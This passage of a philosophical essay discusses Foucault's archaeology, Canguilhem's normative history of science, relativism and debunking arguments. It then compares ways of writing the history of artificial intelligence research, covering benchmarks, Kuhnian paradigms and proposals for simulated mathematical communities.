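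Foucault could reply that a neutral historian is free to record which results later scientists kept. A historian can establish what people did without judging the results. But the same historian could not say that engineers kept Newton's mechanics because it is very nearly correct at ordinary speeds. Other explanations, such as habit or the influence of textbooks, may be right in some cases, but a historian who rules out the simplest explanation in advance does not seem neutral.

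Canguilhem's norm is also more than the approval of present-day scientists. In his work on medicine, he had argued that healthy people are those who can adopt new norms when their circumstances change, rather than those who match an average. Chimisso (2003) asks whether this is the same norm that Canguilhem used in his histories. Macherey sees a close connection. On his reading, scientists such as Galileo and Darwin committed themselves to ideas before the evidence was conclusive and accepted the risk of being wrong. Canguilhem's *A Vital Rationalist*, a volume of selected writings, presents the history of science as the history of a discourse "subject to the norm of critical rectification". Linnaeus removed the male plants from one of his pots to find out whether he was right, and an account that mentioned only the rules for describing stamens would leave out that purpose.

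This is a good argument for including the aim of truth in a history of science, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Canguilhem wanted. One can describe two people trying to win a game of chess without saying who won. Similarly, a historian can report that Linnaeus and Spallanzani both aimed at the truth and leave open which of them reached it. To show that bracketing truth leaves something out, Canguilhem has to appeal to the survival of certain results as well as the scientists' intentions.

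Macherey thinks the two approaches can coexist. Canguilhem described the episteme as a kind of humus in which only certain forms of discourse can grow, and wondered whether it was anything more than a "being of reason", something that exists only in thought. Macherey answers that it could still be useful, just as Kant thought certain ideas can guide research without describing any object. The archaeologist then studies what was possible in a period, while the historian of science studies what scientists did with those possibilities and whether their work stood up to tests.

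This division of labour agrees with the three kinds of history that Foucault distinguished in 1969, and it is probably the best settlement available. But it justifies only setting the question of truth aside. Describing the conditions that make claims to knowledge possible does not show that those claims are equally valid. Sutton (1997), in *Review of Georges Canguilhem, A Vital Rationalist*, notes that Canguilhem traced how obsessions take hold of scientists' minds throughout history without ever arguing that all claims to knowledge are equally valid.

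### Does Foucault refute himself?

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam discussed Foucault as a relativist whose histories suggest that present beliefs are no more rational than those they replaced. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas was mainly concerned with Foucault's later work on power. In *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity* (1985), he argued that if every claim to truth is only an effect of power, so are the claims in Foucault's own books. Those claims would then be worth no more than their effect on his followers, and there would be no point in using them to unmask psychiatry or criminology.

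The same argument applies to the episteme. Foucault held that all the knowledge of a period depends on its episteme, so any knowledge in *The Order of Things*, published in 1966, must depend on one too. This is consistent, just as a linguist can describe the rules of English while following them. A problem arises if whatever depends on an episteme is true only within it. The claim that truth exists only within an episteme would then be true only within Foucault's own, and it could not establish anything about truth in 1750 or any other period.

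This argument defeats relativism unless relativists can exempt their own statement or explain why anyone outside their episteme should care about it. It doesn't affect bracketing, because a historian who brackets the truth of eighteenth-century botany can still claim to describe eighteenth-century botanists truthfully. Parity is harder to defend, because Foucault presumably thought his account of natural history was closer to the truth than nineteenth-century accounts of it. He could say that he had read the texts more carefully, but then it is hard to see why Cuvier could not have got closer to the truth about animals by examining them more carefully.

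Putnam had two further arguments against relativists in general. One was an objection to philosophers who say that no modern words can express past concepts, which they call incommensurable with modern ones, and then explain those concepts at length. This objection has little force against Foucault. He says that Borges's list is impossible to think, but he expects readers to follow a Renaissance physician's reasoning about aconite and eyes, and they can.

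Putnam also argued that relativists cannot distinguish being right from thinking one is right. This argument works less well against relativism about epistemes than against relativism about private opinions, because Spallanzani could be wrong by standards he accepted. But a relativist about epistemes would have to say that a whole period cannot be wrong if everyone follows its rules. Renaissance physicians who treated head wounds with walnuts followed the rules of resemblance, and it is hard to believe that this made the treatment work.

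Foucault acknowledged that history shaped his own work. In the 1970 foreword he wrote that he could hardly claim his discourse was independent of "conditions and rules of which I am very largely unaware". In *The Archaeology of Knowledge* he said that people cannot fully describe the rules of their own time because they speak from within them, so an archaeologist does better with a period that is close to the present but already different from it. The 1966 preface ends with the ground "once more stirring under our feet", which suggests that he thought the modern episteme had become visible because it was ending.

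These candid remarks are enough for someone who only sets truth aside, but they do not help a relativist. They also give Foucault's readers a practical reason for caution. He wrote when French intellectuals were fascinated by systems of signs, and he found that Classical knowledge was a system of signs. He may have been well placed to notice this, or he may have read the interests of the 1960s into the texts. The only way to find out is to go back to Linnaeus and the grammarians, which presupposes that an account of them can be right or wrong.

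Gary Gutting defends Foucault by reading his claims narrowly. In *Michel Foucault's Archaeology of Scientific Reason* (1989), he argues that archaeology involves no general scepticism or relativism, and that Foucault questioned particular disciplines whose authority seemed doubtful without challenging the truths of mathematics and physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly describes the human sciences as the focus of his criticism, and suggests that he was milder about medicine than about psychiatry because medicine has "a substantial core of objective truth".

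This reading fits Foucault's choice of subjects, and it answers the charge that he refuted himself, since it leaves him making no general claim about truth that could apply to his own work. It fits less well with his language in 1966, when he wrote of the conditions of all knowledge. Gutting's readers may also not notice that somebody has to judge medicine and psychiatry by a norm to decide that medicine has a core of truth and psychiatry much less of one. Gutting therefore defends Foucault against Putnam and Habermas by conceding a good part of what Canguilhem had said.

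Foucault may have been willing to concede it. In his essay on Canguilhem, written in 1978 to introduce the English translation of *The Normal and the Pathological* and later revised, he called Canguilhem a philosopher of error, who starts from error to pose the problem of truth. In this essay, the history of science is the history of discourses that keep correcting themselves because their authors are trying to tell the truth. It is neither a slow unveiling of the truth nor a mere series of opinions. Foucault also connects Canguilhem's work with a question inherited from the Enlightenment. Sabot quotes him as asking how a form of reason can claim to be universal although it develops through contingent events. Foucault treats this claim to universality as something still to be examined, whereas a relativist would have dismissed it.

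### When an origin is a reason for doubt

A claim can be the outcome of contingent historical forces and also a scientifically grounded truth. Linnaeus's conclusion about hemp depended on a way of describing plants that botanists might never have adopted, and he also had good evidence for it. Many people read Foucault for reasons to doubt something, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the two when it says that he undermined the claims of the human sciences by showing that they are "the outcome of contingent historical forces, not scientifically grounded truths".

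Philosophers have recently paid much attention to *debunking*, the attempt to discredit a belief by explaining where it came from. Guy Kahane set out the usual form of the argument in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011). It needs one premise about what caused the belief and another that this cause does not track the truth, meaning roughly that it would have produced the belief whether or not the belief was true. History can supply the first premise, but establishing the second takes further work.

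A little arithmetic makes the difference clear. The odds that a claim is true, given that somebody has come to believe it, are

odds beforehand × P(belief if the claim is true) / P(belief if the claim is false).

Suppose the odds that hemp needs pollen are even, and that a botanist who does Linnaeus's experiment has a 90 per cent chance of concluding that it does if this is true, and a 10 per cent chance if it is false. When he reaches that conclusion, the odds rise from even to 9 to 1. Now take a farmer who would call the coarser plant male whichever plant produced the pollen. His belief may be true, but he would be just as likely to hold it if it were false, so the fact that he holds it leaves the odds unchanged and is no evidence for it.

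The contingency of a belief is therefore not enough to cast doubt on it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that he accepted a distinction in the philosophy of language probably because he had studied at Oxford, and that he would have rejected it had he gone to Harvard. Katia Vavova argues in *Irrelevant Influences* (2018) that such discoveries should lower people's confidence only to the extent that they give good independent reason to think they are mistaken. Cohen should worry if the teaching at Oxford was likely to mislead him, but if he happened to hear a good argument there, he was lucky. Amia Srinivasan takes the possibility of such luck seriously in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (2019), though it offers little comfort because people with bad luck usually think they were lucky too.

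Psychiatry contains clear examples of both kinds. In 1851 the American doctor Samuel Cartwright described a mental disease that supposedly made enslaved people run away. His evidence for the disease was the running away itself, so he would have made the diagnosis however healthy they were. An account of how he came to believe in the disease would have to mention slavery and would leave no reason to believe in it. Bayle, whose description of a diseased brain Foucault contrasted with Pomme's account of hysteria, worked in an asylum at Charenton, near Paris. In the 1820s he linked a form of madness accompanied by paralysis to inflammation of the membranes around the brain. He found the inflammation when he opened patients' bodies, where he might have found nothing. In 1913 researchers found the syphilis bacterium in the brains of patients with the same disease.

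Both doctors had the authority over other people that interested Foucault, so we cannot tell which of them to believe from a general history of that authority. Debunking a diagnosis requires showing that doctors would have made it whatever their patients' condition, while defending it requires identifying an observation that could have counted against it, as Bayle's could have.

Foucault's histories raise a different doubt, which is that even scientists who test their claims carefully can test only the ideas they have thought of. Naturalists who compared plants by their visible parts could correct each other's descriptions for decades without considering that the plants might share ancestors. Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of the theories that later replaced their own, and that today's scientists have no good reason to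 suppose they are different. If he is right, the contingency of a period's concepts is a reason to doubt that its best theory will never be replaced. It is a much weaker reason to doubt a result such as Linnaeus's, which botanists could check without having the right theory of how plants are related.

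## Two ways to write the history of artificial intelligence research

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) can measure what a program does without agreeing on what intelligence is, just as the botanists who tested hemp could check a result without settling the theory behind it. Some authors write the field's history as a series of better scores or methods. Others ask how a score came to count as a scientific result, which is closer to Foucault's question.

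### Rising scores

A *benchmark* is a standard test for comparing programs. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), it has four parts: a problem, a dataset divided between training and evaluation, a measure such as accuracy, and a public leaderboard.

One recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test in which the player has to work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people could solve every puzzle environment, while the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent.

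If a later model solved many more of these puzzles under the same conditions, that would be progress in Laudan's sense. A historian could record the gain without deciding whether the test measures reasoning.

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* tells the history of benchmarks, the shared tests used in machine learning, as an unlikely success. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs find patterns in data instead of following rules written by people. Statisticians advised researchers to keep their test data locked away, since people who see the same test repeatedly may adapt their methods to its answers. Machine learning researchers instead put the data on the internet for everyone to use. The book calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because they worked when, by the statisticians' reasoning, they should not have.

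### Dhar's four paradigms

*The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (Dhar, 2023) uses Kuhn's terms to divide the field's history into four paradigms, each of which overcame an obstacle that had held back the one before.

In medical diagnosis, for example, engineers from the late 1960s to the late 1980s built *expert systems* by turning specialists' knowledge into if-then rules. This could take years, and the systems often failed at common sense. With the machine learning of the late 1980s and 1990s, a program could instead learn which features predicted pneumonia from the records of patients with and without it. But somebody still had to turn each scan into words the program could use, such as "inflammation". *Deep learning*, which uses neural networks with many layers, removed much of that work because the network could process the scan directly. A network trained on hospital records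 for one task was still of little use for another. Dhar's fourth paradigm, general intelligence, began with models such as GPT-3, which people can use for many tasks without training a new model for each.

Dhar's history is more cumulative than Kuhn's. In his summary, each paradigm adds a source of knowledge to the previous ones: first human experts, then databases, then images and sound, and finally everything. But he mentions one loss of the kind that interested Kuhn. People could read the rules of an expert system but find it very hard to interpret the connections in a neural network.

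It is also a recurrent history, since Dhar identifies the obstacles from the standpoint of 2023. He reported that ChatGPT misunderstood the sentence "the trophy wouldn't fit into the suitcase because it was too small", taking "it" to mean the trophy. Later models have no trouble with such sentences, so anyone continuing his history would have to look elsewhere for the current obstacle. The older obstacles depend less on hindsight, because Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky, two leading AI researchers, were warning the public about the limits of expert systems by 1984.

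Dhar comes close to Foucault's subject when he writes that machine learning had its own criterion for what counts as knowledge, accurate prediction. He links this to Karl Popper's view that good theories make bold predictions, but does not explain how researchers came to adopt the criterion.

### How a score became a result

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, do explain it, using 45 interviews, archives and an analysis of 90,000 papers. For decades the main American funder of AI research was DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, which gave large grants to a few leading researchers and asked for little in return. Its managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work. According to a DARPA-commissioned history, they relied on signs such as "body language, perspiration, and nervousness" when researchers presented their projects.

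In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a competition. Each team's program would transcribe new recordings, and the team that got the most words right would receive the grant. Every team had to share its methods. His colleague Charles Wayne organised the first contest in 1987, between a system based on linguistic rules and a statistical one. Linguists had dismissed the statistical approach as "dumb engineering", but it won narrowly that year and decisively the next.

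Counting correct words is a crude measure, since a program that transcribes "do not operate" as "do now operate" gets two of the three words right but reverses the meaning. Still, the count settled a dispute that years of argument had not. Researchers adopted benchmarks in other areas, and eventually a record score became necessary, though not sufficient, for publishing at the main machine learning conferences.

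Other standards became less common. Early papers often included a *learning curve*, a graph of a program's accuracy against the number of training examples. Most authors later replaced it with a table of final accuracy. If one program reaches 90 per cent after a thousand examples and another reaches 91 per cent after a million, the table shows only that the second is better.

Koch and Peterson take their concepts from Kuhn and from sociologists such as Pierre Bourdieu, not from Foucault, but their question is similar to his. Foucault asked what Linnaeus had to do for contemporaries to accept his writing as science, and they ask what an AI researcher had to do for colleagues to accept a contribution. The benchmark also resembles what Foucault called epistemologization, in which some statements become the test for the rest. Koch and Peterson can say who introduced the rule and why, and that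 the people who followed it knew what it was. Foucault could say neither about the rules he attributed to botanists and bankers.

### Mackenzie's archaeology

The sociologist Adrian Mackenzie openly used Foucault's method in *Machine Learners* (2017), subtitled "archaeology of a data practice". The statements he studies include equations, tables, graphs and computer code as well as manuals, tutorials and research papers. He learned to use machine learning methods himself, and by "machine learners" he means both the people and the programs.

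Foucault looked for rules for forming objects and concepts, while Mackenzie looks for operations, the repeatable steps by which people turn measurements into data and data into predictions. He calls the way these steps connect a *diagram*, a term from Gilles Deleuze's reading of Foucault. Klausner explains in a review of the book that a diagram connects different fields without having a meaning of its own. The same operations work, for example, on data about breast cancer and on pictures of cats.

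This is rather like Foucault's comparison of plants with coins, but the similarity between the fields is much easier to explain. Researchers carry the same software and textbooks from one field to the next, so nobody needs to suppose that they share a hidden foundation.

Mackenzie's example is the genome, which he argues, in Klausner's summary, becomes a stable object of research through a particular combination of genetics, computing and machine learning. His chapter on it takes part of its title from *regularization*, a technique that penalises complicated answers. Geneticists need something like it because they often measure far more genes than they have patients.

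A tiny invented case shows why the technique matters. Suppose two patients are equally ill, with a score of 3, and a geneticist has measured three genes in each:

| | Gene A | Gene B | Gene C | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First patient | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Second patient | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Adding A and B gives the right severity for both patients, and so does multiplying C by three. A program that penalises large multipliers will select A and B, because 1 + 1 is less than 3, while one that penalises the number of genes will select C. The list of genes that "predict the disease" therefore depends partly on a rule the geneticist chose before looking at the patients.

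The geneticist has not necessarily invented the connection. If a third patient has readings of 2, 2 and 1, the first program predicts a severity of 4 and the second a severity of 3, and a doctor can check which prediction is closer to the actual severity.

Klausner admires how closely Mackenzie follows the practice, but complains that he comes to share its practitioners' indifference to where the data came from. Matteo Pasquinelli and Vladan Joler make a much larger claim in a text for the Gwangju Biennale, a South Korean art festival. They write that machine learning replaces "an episteme of causation" with one of automated correlations. The speech contests fit this description because a program that found patterns in sounds beat one that applied a theory of language. But medical researchers still run trials to find out whether a drug causes a recovery, so "replaces" is too strong. Showing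 that a new episteme in Foucault's sense has emerged would require comparing several sciences, as he did, including some that have not adopted machine learning.

### Where the histories conflict

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest for identifying objects in photographs, with an error rate more than ten percentage points below its nearest rival's. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) therefore treats 2013 as the first year of a paradigm shift, and Dhar also counts deep learning as a new paradigm.

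Koch and Peterson conclude that deep learning won because it made the best use of more data and faster computers, not because of a major intellectual advance. This conflicts with Dhar's account, which defines a paradigm as a way of thinking. AlexNet's design was nearly the same as that of LeNet, a network from 1989. The main difference was size, about 60 million adjustable connections compared with 10,000, and training a network that large was possible because its makers used graphics cards built for video games. The evidence supports Koch and Peterson on why the change came when it did, since computers had changed much more than the design. Dhar can still argue that most researchers adopted the way of thinking only after 2012, and for Kuhn a paradigm belongs to a community.

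The two histories also differ on which change was most important, but their judgements are compatible because they answer different questions. In a history of methods, the most important change is probably AlexNet, while in a history of what counts as a result it is the speech contests of the late 1980s, because AlexNet won by a rule that was already in force. Foucault similarly argued that Darwin's theory of evolution changed biology's scientific standards without changing the basis Cuvier had given it.

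There is also little real disagreement about when benchmarks began. Koch and Peterson describe DARPA's system as radically new, whereas *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes benchmarks from the late 1950s. Researchers could easily have used such tests for thirty years before anyone made them a condition of funding or publication.

The histories are harder to reconcile on whether benchmarks were good for the field. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls deep learning a triumph for benchmarks. Koch and Peterson acknowledge the rapid progress but describe the outcome as a "monoculture", in which work on other methods stagnated after 2013. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* adds that benchmarking and deep learning reinforced each other. Benchmarks reward accuracy, at which large networks excel, and reviewers have little else to judge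 these networks by because they are so hard to interpret. A historian can accept that the field both progressed and narrowed, but nobody knows whether AI would have developed faster or slower with a wider range of methods, because there is no alternative history to compare.

### A thousand histories of mathematics

In *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, the mathematicians Hadari and Koberda (2026) propose a way to get more than one history of mathematics. They suggest building a thousand isolated communities of AI programs, each of which would develop its own mathematics. Nobody has carried out the experiment.

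Hadari and Koberda wrote just after Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers. The proof was about seventeen million lines of computer-checkable code, and the organisations behind the checking software certified it the next day. Hadari and Koberda ask what this gave mathematicians. It gave them public grounds for accepting the theorem, but explaining why the argument works was a further task. A history of progress can record when the conjecture was settled, while Foucault's kind of history would also ask how a computer's certificate came to be sufficient grounds for accepting a theorem.

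Hadari and Koberda start from Philip Kitcher's description of a mathematical practice, which has five parts: its language, accepted statements, forms of reasoning, important questions, and standards such as rigour. New theorems add to the accepted statements, but for Kitcher progress can change all five parts. Hadari and Koberda add a sixth, the community's mental and computing capacities. They would give several communities a common goal, vary these conditions between them, and see which concepts each one develops. One community might rely entirely on experiments, and another might use a logic that tolerates contradictions.

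A concept that keeps appearing under very different conditions would be a "conceptual attractor". A concept is *contingent* if some communities reach the goal with it and others without it. Hadari and Koberda measure this by calculating the proportion of communities reaching the goal that have the concept, excluding those where the comparison is inconclusive. The concept counts as contingent if this proportion is strictly between 0 and 1.

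Suppose 600 of the thousand communities succeed. The concept is present in 300 of them and absent from 100, and nobody can tell about the other 200. Counting only the clear cases, the proportion is 300 out of 400, or 75 per cent. But if the concept is present in all the doubtful cases, the true figure is 500 out of 600, or 83 per cent, and if it is in none of them, the figure is 50 per cent. There could be many doubtful cases, because a community might have a familiar concept in a form that no human recognises. Hadari and Koberda call this the translation problem and have no general solution to it.

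They also suggest training communities only on mathematics from before a certain date. This could test Cavaillès's claim that Cantor's infinite numbers were unforeseeable but necessary. Researchers could give the communities the mathematics of 1860 and Cantor's problem about trigonometric series. If nearly all of them arrived at infinite numbers, Cavaillès's word "necessary" would look more reasonable. If many solved the problem another way, the concept would look more like an accident of European history. The researchers would have to train new models, because an existing model told to forget later mathematics would still be influenced by it. Even then, the communities might agree only because their programs were built alike.

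Even if a concept is contingent, the theorems that use it are no less true. Hadari and Koberda hold that a proof's validity within a given framework does not depend on who found the proof or how.

Hadari and Koberda discuss *The Order of Things* and call their analogy with Foucault's epistemes "imperfect". They do not know whether anyone can produce an episteme by changing a community's starting conditions, or whether artificial histories reveal anything about the human one. If their proposal succeeded, it would show that mathematics can develop in different ways, but not that European mathematicians could have taken another course. An episteme also connects several fields, while their main proposal covers only mathematics, though they mention extending it to physics, biology and other subjects. A closer test of Foucault's claim would require each community to develop several subjects, so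 that researchers could see whether its biology resembled its economics more than it resembled other communities' biology.
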